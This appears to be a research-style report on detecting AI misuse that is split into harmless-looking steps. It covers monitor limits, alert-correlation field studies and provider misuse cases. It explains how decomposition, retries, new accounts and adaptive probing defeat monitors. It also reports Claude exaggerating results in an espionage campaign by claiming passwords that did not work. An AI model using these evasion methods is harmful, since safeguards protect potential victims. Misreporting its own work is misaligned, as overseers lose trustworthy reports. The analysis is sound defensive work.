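
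attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of honest requests that the monitor blocks during one campaign, counting only requests for the same steps as the attack. D is the sum, over all the harmful tasks, of the number of honest requests for the step in each task that the fewest honest users request.

The formula follows from the assumption. If a monitor blocks the attacker's request for some step with probability r, it must also block each honest request for that step with probability r. If there are c honest requests for the step, the monitor blocks r × c of them on average. Since the attacker needs every step, the monitor can disrupt the task while blocking the fewest honest requests by targeting the step with the smallest c.

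For the theft, suppose honest users make the following requests during the campaign.

| Step | Honest requests for the same thing |
|---|---|
| Map a network | 40 |
| Test passwords | 10 |
| Export a table | 25 |
| Upload a file | 60 |

If this is the only task to protect against, D is 10. A monitor can reduce attack success to 50% by refusing all password tests in a randomly chosen half of the campaigns and none in the rest, which blocks five honest requests on average. Refusing every password test stops the attack every time but blocks all ten honest ones. If the operator will block at most 1% of the 135 honest requests, B is 1.35 and the attack succeeds at least 86.5% of the time.

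This is a limit for an ideal monitor, one that knows exactly what every request provides. Real monitors also make mistakes about that.

The limit depends on honest users being as hard to recognise as the attacker. If honest users keep returning through the same accounts while the attacker arrives through new ones, a monitor can treat new accounts as more suspicious. Sun and colleagues calculated both extremes for a set of tasks they built. Stopping every attack meant blocking 17.5% of honest users' matching requests when those users also came through new accounts, but 0.8% when they came through stable, recognisable accounts. Across 800 randomly generated arrangements between these extremes, the median attack success was 80% when the monitor could block 1% of matching requests.

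### What retries do

An attacker can ask again after a refusal. To stop someone who makes up to R attempts at a step, a monitor has to refuse all R, and an honest user who keeps trying then also receives R refusals. The same budget therefore buys less protection:

attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d[R − (R − 1)β]))

Here β is the share of honest requests, including retries, that the monitor blocks, and d corresponds to D as a share of honest requests before retries. In the theft, d is 10/135, or 0.074. With β at 1%, the lowest possible attack success rises as follows.

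| Attempts allowed at each step | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% |
| 2 | 93.2% |
| 5 | 97.3% |
| 16 | 99.1% |

Retries also reduce the advantage of having recognisable honest accounts. In the favourable case above, a monitor that blocked 1% of matching requests could stop every attack on the first attempt, but attacks succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

The result depends partly on how the operator counts harm to honest users. If the operator counts people who never get an answer instead of blocked requests, retries do not change the trade-off. An honest user refused five times in a row then counts as one failure instead of five.

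A patient attacker can also learn from which requests the service allows. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, an attacker who adapted using only this information succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who did not adapt. The monitor cannot learn in the same way, because a refusal does not reveal whether the person refused was an attacker.

### Ten policies on matched requests

Sun and colleagues also tested monitors on 91 programming tasks with harmful purposes, run only in a closed environment. Commercial models refused each task when given it whole, and the attacker's own model could not complete it alone. But when that model split a task into two to six pieces, a commercial service supplied every piece and the assembled program worked. The researchers then collected 11,393 benign requests whose answers passed the same tests as the attack pieces, and used 1.5 million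 unrelated requests as background.

Each monitor was allowed to block at most 1% of the matched benign requests and 0.5% of the background. Of the ten policies, one was no defence, eight were monitors that a service could build, and one had a list of exactly what each request provided. The table gives results for single attempts, first on the main test tasks and then on types of task not used to build the monitors.

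| Policy | Attack success, main tasks | Matched benign blocked | Attack success, new types | Matched benign blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Adapted clustering monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Direct judgement by a language model | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
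| Exact list of what each request provides | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

Every policy either stayed within the limits and stopped almost no attacks, or stopped more of them by blocking too many honest requests. On the new types of task, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time against every policy within the limits, and always succeeded when the attacker could try twice.

These results provide little evidence about how well the original clustering monitor and TwinGate work. To compare all the monitors fairly, Sun and colleagues rebuilt the clustering monitor with a small language model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. The matched benign requests opened with a long passage of background, so those characters almost never included the question itself. TwinGate read less than 5% of a typical request. A repaired version that read more could recognise attack pieces among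 background requests, but there was still no threshold at which it blocked anything while meeting both limits.

The policy with the exact list is better evidence because it made no recognition errors. It kept one record for all accounts and blocked any request that would complete a harmful set. This stopped every attack, but it also refused more than a fifth of the matched benign requests, because requests from unrelated users often combined to complete a harmful set. When the policy kept a separate record for each account, attackers with new accounts always succeeded, and no honest user had a request refused.

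The researchers made roles exchangeable in the benchmark by picking at random which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so a monitor could identify the attacker's request only by luck. The experiment therefore confirms the calculation and shows how far practical monitors fall short of it. It remains unknown whether roles are exchangeable on a real service. Sun and colleagues note that no public data record which users combine answers elsewhere.

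### Why one experiment found a benefit and the other did not

The two studies used different benign traffic. Brown and colleagues used recordings of agents that fixed software, worked at a command line, served customers or browsed the web. Few of those conversations would resemble a break-in, so a monitor could gain a lot by recognising that a group of requests looked like hacking. Sun and colleagues compared each attack piece with benign requests for the same thing, so recognising hacking did not help. Their data are still consistent with Brown and colleagues' more hopeful result, because five of the eight scoring methods separated requests for attack pieces from unrelated background almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.97).

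How much the limit matters therefore depends on how many honest users ask for the same steps. In one of the test streams, matched requests made up only 0.061% of benign traffic. The policy with the exact list blocked a quarter of them, or about one in 6,400 of all benign requests. On a service with a million benign requests a day, it would refuse about 155, nearly all from the 610 that resembled attack steps. A provider might find that acceptable, but the security professionals who sent those 610 requests would be refused a quarter of the time. For this reason, Sun and colleagues consider an average over all traffic misleading.

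The studies also differ in what the service can observe. The agents in the clustering experiment did the work themselves, and in one published example several accounts examined the same file. A shared file or target is evidence that requests are linked. The red team scattered clusters by changing the wording, which suggests that the monitor relied on such details. In the other study, the attacker collected answers and assembled them elsewhere. Sun and colleagues state that their proof does not cover independent evidence of what happened when the work was done.

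In the four-step theft, if four accounts direct agents at the same database server, db-7, the service has a reason to link them besides similar wording. But the shared target doesn't show whether the users have permission to access it. If the accounts only ask for advice or pieces of code, the proven limit applies in full.

### Verified identity

Knowing who is behind each account would remove most of the difficulty. For comparison, Sun and colleagues gave a hypothetical monitor the hidden information about who combined the answers. Because it kept one record for each actual user, it stopped every attack and blocked no honest requests.

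Providers now check users' identities before granting access to their strongest security features. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, which give access to increasingly dangerous capabilities. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier and must provide a government identity document and possibly a live photograph. Organisations must also provide their registration details. OpenAI requires a similar check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 2026 individual members have also had to log in with a physical security key or return to standard access. The key makes a verified account harder to steal or share.

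Most customers don't go through these checks. According to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks*, Anthropic asks ordinary users for identification only in specific situations. An attack made of harmless-looking steps might never need the restricted features, so it could run entirely on unverified accounts. Verifying everyone would prevent that, but it would considerably reduce privacy and exclude people who have no accepted document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, digital identity cards and student cards. Verified people could also still pass answers to one another.

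### Making new accounts expensive

New accounts are easy to obtain today. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes commercial services that resell access to its models through large networks of fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company as saying that one network had more than 20,000 such accounts.

A fee or deposit would hurt a network of that size but do less against a single theft. In Sun and colleagues' tests with up to five attempts at each step, attacks used an average of 3.5 to 5.4 accounts, depending on the monitor. At $50 an account, that is less than $300, which would be a small expense for someone who expects to steal a valuable database. Every honest newcomer would also have to pay the fee.

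The main benefit would come from limiting retries. If every new attempt needs a new account that takes weeks to become trusted, an attacker gets closer to the single attempt in the first formula. A monitor can then benefit from honest users' stable accounts, provided most people with a legitimate need for risky steps have one. Attackers might respond by buying or stealing established accounts.

### Approving particular people for particular work

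Scoped authorisation gives risky capabilities only to approved customers, for a stated kind of work, which reduces D in the formula. Suppose eight of the ten honest users who ask to test passwords have approval, and the monitor exempts them. That leaves two unapproved honest requests, so D falls from 10 to 2. With the same budget of 1.35 blocked requests, the lowest possible attack success falls from 86.5% to 32.5%.

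Anthropic's middle tier, for penetration testing, is open only to organisations, with at most 75 users in each. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, and work for outside clients needs a separate approval. In OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, now part of a product suite called Daybreak, the relaxed safeguards apply only after an administrator enables them. Customers may not resell access or share it with outsiders.

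These rules make it clearer who is responsible for a request, but they depend largely on what customers declare about their targets. A signed list of permitted machines for each test would help, because the monitor could check the target of every tool call against it. The list would make no difference for questions about methods, which name no target.

Approval also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on penetration-testing applications within two weeks, but reviews were taking longer in autumn 2026. The example above works only because the monitor becomes stricter with testers who are still waiting for approval. Thieves may also target approved accounts. Anthropic limits that risk by requiring API keys, the codes programs use to log in, to expire within seven days, and it plans to stop accepting these keys in the lowest tier from 15 December 2026.

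All three remedies work only at the provider that adopts them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has found attackers using cheap open models and buying access from illegal resellers. A provider has no record of what someone does with an open model on their own computer, and its logs show a reseller's customers under the reseller's accounts.

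## How alert correlation has performed in working networks

Company security teams have had alert correlation tools for more than twenty years, and they know far more about their own networks than AI providers know about their customers' work. Their records are therefore the best available guide to how an agent monitor built on the same methods might perform outside experiments.

The people who built the early correlators usually tested them too. *Validation of sensor alert correlators* (Haines, Ryder and colleagues, 2003) describes the first experimental validation of correlation systems as a field. It aimed to measure how well the correlators could collectively recognise attacks and identify their targets, which defenders need to know so they can protect the right machine. A collective score probably overstates how well any single product would perform, because one correlator can catch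 what another misses and a company may run only one.

*Alert Correlation* (Pouget and Dacier, 2003) reviewed published research and the tools companies could buy, and found that most of the tools used simpler techniques than the research did. One obstacle was that different sensors reported alerts in different formats. DARPA had started a project to create a common language for them, but vendors showed little interest and its development ended in 1999.

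### Four years of alerts at a research centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and responds to attacks. The nine-member SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois protects a network with more than 17,000 active users. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 from NCSA's network monitor, Zeek (formerly Bro), and compared them with the SOC's own reports on 11 successful attacks in the same period.

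For the last 19 months, they also sorted the alerts by cause. A "benign trigger" is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

Only three attacks produced the 1,114 alerts in the first row, and one of them produced 1,101. The other two produced 13 alerts among 14.4 million.

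Authorised security testing was a major source of alerts on this network. Security firms that tested and audited it with NCSA's agreement set off about 2.7 million alerts, or roughly 2,400 for each alert from a successful attack. The researchers could recognise these firms by their known addresses, but some legitimate activity was less well documented. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test its defences.

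Zeek's alerts led the SOC to seven of the 11 successful attacks. Users reported two others, and other tools or outside parties revealed the remaining two. Most of the useful alerts came after the break-in, when the intruder began noisy activity such as scanning or guessing passwords. Zeek raised no relevant alerts about intruders who used stolen accounts to take a few documents or send a small number of phishing emails, so correlating its alerts could not have exposed them.

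### One break-in, before and after

The attack with 1,101 alerts took place in November 2021. At 3:42 a.m., an intruder entered a database server using a username that had no password. This raised no alert. Two minutes later, the server began scanning machines elsewhere, and Zeek raised its first alert. An analyst noticed the attack and cut the server off at 7:11.

By then Zeek had raised 1,100 alerts about that server. The average machine at NCSA produced 0.14 alerts in a four-hour period, so counting alerts per machine would have made the server stand out. The delay probably had more to do with the time of day. More attacks on NCSA began outside working hours than during them, but the SOC discovered most attacks during working hours.

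About a month before the break-in, the intruder's address had scanned at least 175 machines, including the database server, on five different days. Each scan raised an alert, but the alerts were too weak to attract attention. Yang and colleagues see this as a missed chance to intervene early.

Acting on those five alerts would have been harder than it looks in hindsight. NCSA's automatic defences blocked 721,169 attacking addresses over the 19 months, and about a quarter of them, around 180,000, were active on more than one day. A correlator could easily have linked the five scans, but it would have needed something else to distinguish this address from all the others.

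### What grouping and blocking achieved

The clearest measured benefit at NCSA came from the simplest kind of correlation, which groups alerts with the same cause. When one address scans many machines, Zeek raises a single alert for the whole scan. Yang and colleagues undid this grouping by using connection logs to create a separate alert for each scanned machine. The total rose from 14.4 million to 49.5 million, which means grouping had removed about 71% of the alerts.

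Grouping the alerts had also removed information that other kinds of correlation need. The grouped alerts did not list the scanned machines, so only 52% of all alerts identified a victim. A program that links a scan to a later break-in on the same machine would have had nothing to match in the other 48%. The connection logs contain the missing addresses, but NCSA deletes them after two years because they take up so much space. A provider that compresses agent logs would also have to choose between saving space and keeping detail, and would do well to keep at least the target of every action.

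NCSA also introduced a system that automatically blocks addresses when their activity matches high-confidence patterns. It handled 44.9% of the alerts in the 19 months, leaving about 13,800 a day for people to review. Reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 140 people working full time.

Average daily alerts were more than five times higher before this system was in place, but blocking does not explain the whole difference. The earlier period included an unusually intense wave of scanning by a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), and the SOC had improved its rules by the later period.

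Some of the improvement came from studying past attacks. In one case, an intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency, and Zeek raised no alert. The SOC added a rule for this behaviour, which later caught someone mining with an internal account. This is a confirmed success, but it came from a better single alert rather than from linking several.

Yang and colleagues also tested a way to combine weak signals. They ranked alert types by rarity, then scored each machine each day by adding up the ranks of the different types it triggered. All three attacks from the final 19 months produced unusually high scores, which supports the idea that an odd combination of minor alerts can reveal an attack. But three attacks is a very small sample, and the researchers chose which measures to present after seeing how well each one separated the attacks from other activity.

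### How analysts cope with alarms

Many SOCs collect their alerts in a SIEM (security information and event management) tool, which gathers records from many systems and applies correlation rules that people have written. SIEMs are the usual way to correlate alerts in working networks.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Interviewees valued SIEMs for combining events from different systems and for letting them write their own correlation rules, but the paper concluded that analysts were usually better than the software at connecting patterns. Six interviewees said that SIEMs' reliance on people to filter out false alarms was a weakness.

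The paper's title comes from one lead analyst's estimate that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives. The interviews suggest that most such alarms were benign triggers. For example, one customer apparently sold a folding table described as a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm.

The distinction may explain why an earlier study, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), reached a different conclusion. The 18 SOC members interviewed for it did not consider false positives a major problem. Analysts may not call an alarm false if the tool did what it was designed to do, but they still have to spend time on it.

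Five of the seven SOCs that Alahmadi and colleagues visited monitored other companies' networks. Analysts there depended on what customers chose to share, and customers did not always tell them about system changes. One interviewee said analysts tended to report doubtful alarms to customers as a precaution. A provider that monitors its customers' agents is in a similar position and will often know even less about the systems those agents work on.

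Analysts can also reach the right decision without understanding what happened. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases based on real alarms from their own workplace. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was true or false in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the cause. So in at least 44% of the answers, the decision was right but the explanation was wrong or imprecise. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain the alarms well.

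The study covers only one SOC and six cases, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. It still suggests that correlation can do more than reduce the number of alarms, because an attack hypothesis gives the analyst an explanation to check. It also gives reason for caution about training a monitor on analysts' past explanations, since many of those explanations may be wrong even when the decision was correct.

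### Provenance detectors on real machines

HOLMES, which uses expert rules, separated attacks from harmless activity almost perfectly in exercises run for DARPA. Most newer provenance-based detectors instead learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these newer detectors on data from two commercial security services, one with about 5,000 users with Windows machines and the other with about 10,000 with Linux servers in the cloud.

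The researchers used two real attacks. In the first, intruders exploited weak database passwords to install cryptocurrency-mining software on more than 2,000 cloud machines. In the second, an intruder who had entered a computer before any provenance detector was in place sent information from it to an outside site. They also measured false alarms over a week on a machine whose ordinary activity kept changing.

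| Detector | AUC, mining | AUC, information theft | False positive rate on the changing machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodlink | 0.92 | 0.94 | Above 23% |
| Orthrus | 0.64 | 0.54 | Below 1% |
| Kairos | 0.56 | 0.48 | Below 12% |
| Flash | 0.54 | 0.49 | Above 23% |
| Magic | 0.39 | 0.42 | Above 23% |

The average AUC was 0.61 for the mining attack and 0.57 for the theft. Excluding Nodlink, the averages were 0.53 and 0.48, about as good as guessing. Orthrus raised few false alarms mainly because it flagged almost nothing. It found 9 of about 31,700 malicious items in the mining attack and none of the 16 in the theft.

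Nodlink did better because it uses the text of commands. The miners had disguised their commands with Base64 encoding, which ordinary programs on that machine rarely used. This is encouraging for agent monitors, which have much more text to analyze.

Even Nodlink produced too many false alarms to be practical without further filtering. On the machine with the information theft, it flagged about 11 of 12 malicious processes in one day, along with about 1,540 harmless ones. Because of the base-rate problem, fewer than one flag in 100 was correct, despite the AUC of 0.94.

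In the mining attack, Nodlink flagged about 67,000 items, but these came from only 433 distinct programs, of which 112 were malicious. Grouping the items by program would leave an analyst far less to read, with one example to review from each.

Xiao and colleagues also built a filter that groups similar processes and treats those that occur often as false positives. On Nodlink's results, it cut the false positive rate from about 25% to about 10%. There were about a third as many groups as false alarms, so checking one process per group would cut an analyst's work by about two thirds. These results do not establish that the filter keeps real attacks. It might discard one that runs the same few programs thousands of times, as the miners did.

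Detectors that learned what was normal on one machine did not work well on another. When the researchers trained Nodlink on clean data from a test machine instead of the victim's own records, its AUC for detecting the theft fell from 0.94 to 0.55. Training on the victim's records worked better, even though they already contained traces of the intruder, because they reflected how that computer was used.

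### Why benchmark scores were so high

Researchers have since re-examined the recordings on which many provenance detectors achieved near-perfect results. One problem was that some studies had labelled every item within two links of a known malicious one as malicious, so flagging a harmless neighbour could count as a correct detection. Jiang, Bilot and colleagues (2025), in *ORTHRUS*, checked the recordings by hand and found between 41 and 123 malicious items in each data set, where earlier work had labelled thousands.

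Evaluations also lacked simple detectors for comparison. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight detectors and compared them with Velox, a small neural network that uses only text such as file paths, commands and network addresses. Velox detected attacks as well as the best of the larger systems while using much less time and memory. Bilot and Pasquier (2025) summarize this work in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* and add that some detectors had learned from the data used to test them, and that results could vary widely between identical runs.

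In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) tested an even simpler method, an allowlist that records the names and locations of all programs that run during training, then flags any process with a new name or location. They compared it with four learned detectors on four sets of DARPA recordings, fixing every threshold before the test. The table uses the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high.

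| Recordings | Allowlist precision | Allowlist F1 | Best F1 of a learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 42.9% | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| FiveDirections | 0.3% | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Trace | 5.7% | 0.107 | 0.008 |
| Theia | 17.7% | 0.273 | 0.251 |

The allowlist had the highest F1 score every time, but all the scores were low. A detector could do comparatively well on these recordings just by noticing unfamiliar programs, but that does not show that an allowlist is a good defence. Guerra and colleagues point out that attackers can evade it by using programs already on the machine, as Volt Typhoon did. The agent in the four-step theft could likewise use an ordinary network scanner, database client and upload command, so an allowlist would not help.

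Studies disagree partly because they count different things. On the Cadets recordings, 88% of Velox's flags were correct on average, yet its F1 score was only 0.007 because it missed nearly all the malicious processes. Bilot and colleagues count an attack as detected if the detector finds at least one part of it. That is a reasonable test of whether an analyst would receive a warning, but a poor test of whether the detector could reconstruct the attack.

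More complex methods may still be worthwhile when the records are detailed enough. In the Theia recordings, 87% of the descriptive fields were filled in, compared with 24% in Cadets. Guerra and colleagues' own detector, Theseus, reached an F1 score of 0.62 on Theia with a lower threshold, more than twice the allowlist's score. But they found that threshold by looking at the test results, so a working SOC could not count on choosing it in advance.

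### Breaches in which warnings went unheeded

In November and December 2013, thieves broke into the network of the American retailer Target. They moved financial and personal information about as many as 110 million customers to a server in Eastern Europe, according to *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff. The staff concluded that Target had failed to respond to multiple automated warnings. Some concerned the installation of malware and others the routes the thieves were preparing for taking the data out, according to Consumerist's *Senate Report* (2014).

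Target's main failure seems to have been in how it responded to these warnings. Alahmadi and colleagues describe how the company's SOC in Bangalore picked up an alarm about the malware and passed it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which could have acted on it but did not. A correlator could have joined the warnings into one hypothesis, that someone was preparing to steal data. A report linking the malware to the exit routes might have been more persuasive than the alarm, but there is no way to know.

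Target's security software could also have deleted the malware automatically, but the security team had turned that function off, so the company depended on someone reading the alarm and believing it. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a blog post that collects press coverage of the breach, quotes a Reuters report in which two experts said that most customers also turned it off. The function sometimes mistook harmless data for malware, which could interrupt a company's email and web traffic.

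The same post mentions a breach at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, where hackers repeatedly set off alarms and staff dismissed almost 60,000 of them as false positives. Correlation might have made more difference there. If many of the alarms had the same cause, grouping them would have given staff a much shorter list and made the repetition obvious. This account is weaker evidence because it comes from the press, not an official inquiry.

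The Senate report also has limits. It arranges previously published information by the stages of an attack, which makes it useful for identifying missed opportunities but less reliable for explaining why staff in Minneapolis did nothing. Those staff had to judge the warnings among all the others they received, without knowing which would later matter.

### Attacks missing from the records

The figure of seven detections in 11 attacks at NCSA includes only attacks that somebody eventually noticed. If five more went undiscovered, the alerts detected seven of 16 attacks, or 44%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 3.4 million unexplained alerts could belong to attacks that the SOC missed.

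The test attacks used by Xiao and colleagues have a similar bias. The researchers found them with a rule-based detection system followed by manual analysis, so attacks that triggered no rule had little chance of being included. Those attacks might be even harder for the five detectors to find. The selection may also make rules look better than learned detectors, because rules helped uncover every attack in the test.

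Records can also hide successes. NCSA counts an attack as successful only if the intruder gets in or causes damage. If the SOC had linked the five early scans and blocked the intruder's address, the log would contain one more failed attempt, with no sign that linking had prevented a break-in. A Senate committee wouldn't investigate a theft that a retailer had stopped in time, either. Public accounts of breaches are therefore weak evidence of how often analysts link the warnings and respond correctly.

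Secrecy makes these gaps harder to fill. Yang and colleagues, for example, could publish only a sample of NCSA's alerts. Tests of commercial products may not measure correlation either. In *Correlation, Curation, and Completeness*, the security company Palo Alto Networks notes that in one round of product tests by MITRE, the organisation behind ATT&CK, evaluators assessed each attack sequence separately and left the relationships between sequences out of scope. The company sells correlation software, so it has an interest in making this point, but the measurement is also missing from the field studies described here. None of them reports how often a deployed correlator correctly joined the stages of a real attack, or how often it joined unrelated events.

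## Misuse cases reported by AI companies

Evidence about linking weak signals on live AI services comes mainly from cases that providers publish. Most of the detailed cases below come from Anthropic, so they reflect its customers and detectors.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In 2025, a group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded. The attackers' program held the plan, gave Claude sub-agents separate tasks such as scanning for weaknesses or testing passwords, and collected the results across many sessions. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and most of the tools were open-source ones that security testers also use.

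Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it identified them, so some accounts presumably stayed active for days after detection. By the end, the attackers had used Claude to collect passwords, copy databases and sort stolen data by its intelligence value. They had probably also given other teams their access to the victims' systems, and banning Claude accounts would not remove that access. In one example, Claude took 2 to 6 hours to extract a database and a person took 5 to 20 minutes to review the results, so a provider that checked its alerts once a day could easily have been too late to stop the theft.

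The published account leaves out most of what someone building a monitor would want to know.

| | What Anthropic states | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | The "sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection | Which detector reacted, and whether to volume, duration or content |
| Joining of sessions | Claude kept context across sessions over several days, and investigators mapped the operation | What evidence linked the sessions and accounts, and whether software or people found it |
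| Scale | About 30 targets, with thousands of requests at peak | The number of accounts and sessions |
| Delay | Detection in mid-September, then ten days of investigation | When the campaign began |

Without a start date, nobody outside the company can calculate how long the attack ran unnoticed. The attackers were also conspicuous because they made several requests per second, a rate no person could sustain. Anthropic cites this rate as evidence that the AI worked largely alone, but it may also have helped the company detect the attack. An attacker who spread the same requests over several months might have gone undetected. After the campaign, Anthropic began prototyping early detection of autonomous attacks and developing new ways to investigate distributed ones, which suggests that its existing tools were weak in both areas.

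Claude wrote structured files that listed stolen passwords, discovered services and the progress of each attack, so that operators could resume work after a break. If a later session loaded such a file, a monitor could have used it to link several stages of an attack. But Claude also exaggerated, sometimes claiming to have passwords that did not work. A monitor that relied on the agent's statements could infer break-ins that never happened, so it should check those statements against the tool outputs.

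### Scoring whole accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their activity to the ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques. The espionage group used 30 techniques, while the median account used 16. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30, so counting techniques would not have singled out the group. It differed mainly because its software chained the attack stages together with little human help.

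Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on its activity across Anthropic's chat service, Claude Code and API. The score is the sum of three ratings, for the threat the user poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added the ratings because multiplying them would give zero whenever one rating was zero. A user who had built working malware but had no known victim would then appear to pose no risk.

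The strongest marker of a high score was lateral movement, or moving from one machine to another inside a network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this difference may come from the scoring itself, which gives lateral movement a high weight. Authorised testers also move between machines, and because the study includes no innocent accounts, it can't be used to estimate how many of these testers the score would flag.

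In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that signals for multi-step autonomous attacks were still in development. Anthropic was already blocking prohibited activity, such as ransomware development, in real time on its most capable models, but at the level of single requests.

### How investigators joined accounts

Anthropic has explained most fully how it links accounts in cases of model copying. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A typical request, such as one for a careful data analysis, looked harmless on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns. Investigators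 traced the campaigns to the three companies through internet addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, which is good evidence that a provider can link accounts at scale while a campaign is still running. But copying a model takes enormous repetition, unlike the four-step theft.

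Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists some cases in which one actor used several accounts.

| Case | Accounts | Linking evidence given | Known duration | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model copying attributed to Alibaba | Over 3,500 at the peak | None for the accounts, though requests carried a fixed prompt | At least May to July 2026 | Banned one pool of accounts, after which the traffic moved to another |
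| Invented news stories in Bangladesh | 29, rotated by one person | None, though a program requested batches of fixed sizes | Not given | Bans and new detectors for the same behaviour |
| Monitoring of Chinese dissidents | Two groups | Shared infrastructure | Not given | Bans and mapping of a wider network |
| Phishing pages and spyware aimed at Iranians | Free accounts in 16 one-person organisations | None | Not given | Bans |
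| Software for a Russian drone swarm | Nine | None | Work began in mid-May 2026 | Bans |

Activity on each account can look modest even when the campaign is large. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or at most about 860 per account, which a busy business customer might also reach. In another case, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. If it spread them evenly, each account made fewer than six requests a day, too few for any sensible per-account limit to catch.

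Shared infrastructure is useful evidence for linking activity, but its strength varies. Anthropic connected about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single account because they ran on the same hosting set-up. The sites had also published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. This is much stronger evidence than the commercial VPN exit point that appeared in two cases of Chinese state surveillance, because all customers using the same exit point appear to have the same address.

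Some of the evidence came from outside sources. OpenAI alerted Anthropic to a user in Kenya who had returned after OpenAI removed them from its service, and a tip from an investigative group led to the discovery of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A provider that relied only on its own logs might have missed both cases.

### Harmless pieces on a live service

The Iranian spyware case closely resembles the staged misuse in experiments. The actor divided the work of building phishing pages and spyware into web-development requests that were each harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently when the actor spread the work over later, smaller sessions. Isak and Dressman had found the same weakness in their tests. Anthropic did not report how often the divided requests succeeded,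 so the size of the effect on a live service is unknown.

A group in Yemen likewise spread its work on missile guidance software over many sessions, so that no single session revealed the full purpose. The group test-fired a rocket before Anthropic banned its accounts. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to write as invented people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio produced about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the deception. A monitor would have had to compare conversations, or learn from another source that the apps advertised their members as real people.

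An investigation can also begin with a single alert. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more transmissible. Investigators looked further because the planned site was a military research institute. They uncovered a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to AI models, including Claude. The alert successfully led to a larger hypothesis, although people seem to have done most of the linking.

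### Evaluating review after the event

Investigations like these take too long to complete while a user waits for an answer. AI companies also use delayed review to monitor agents that do internal work, such as writing code or training models. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines this practice, in which an AI monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted and flags suspicious ones, and people then decide whether to respond. This monitoring is meant to catch agents that act against the company, not customers who misuse agents.

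Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm the monitors should find. GovAI concludes that neither company publishes enough to show how well the whole process works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but a later filter can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything employees had independently flagged, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

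GovAI recommends that companies report the share of activity they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a person, and the share of those that the person escalates. The following example uses invented numbers to show why all three matter.

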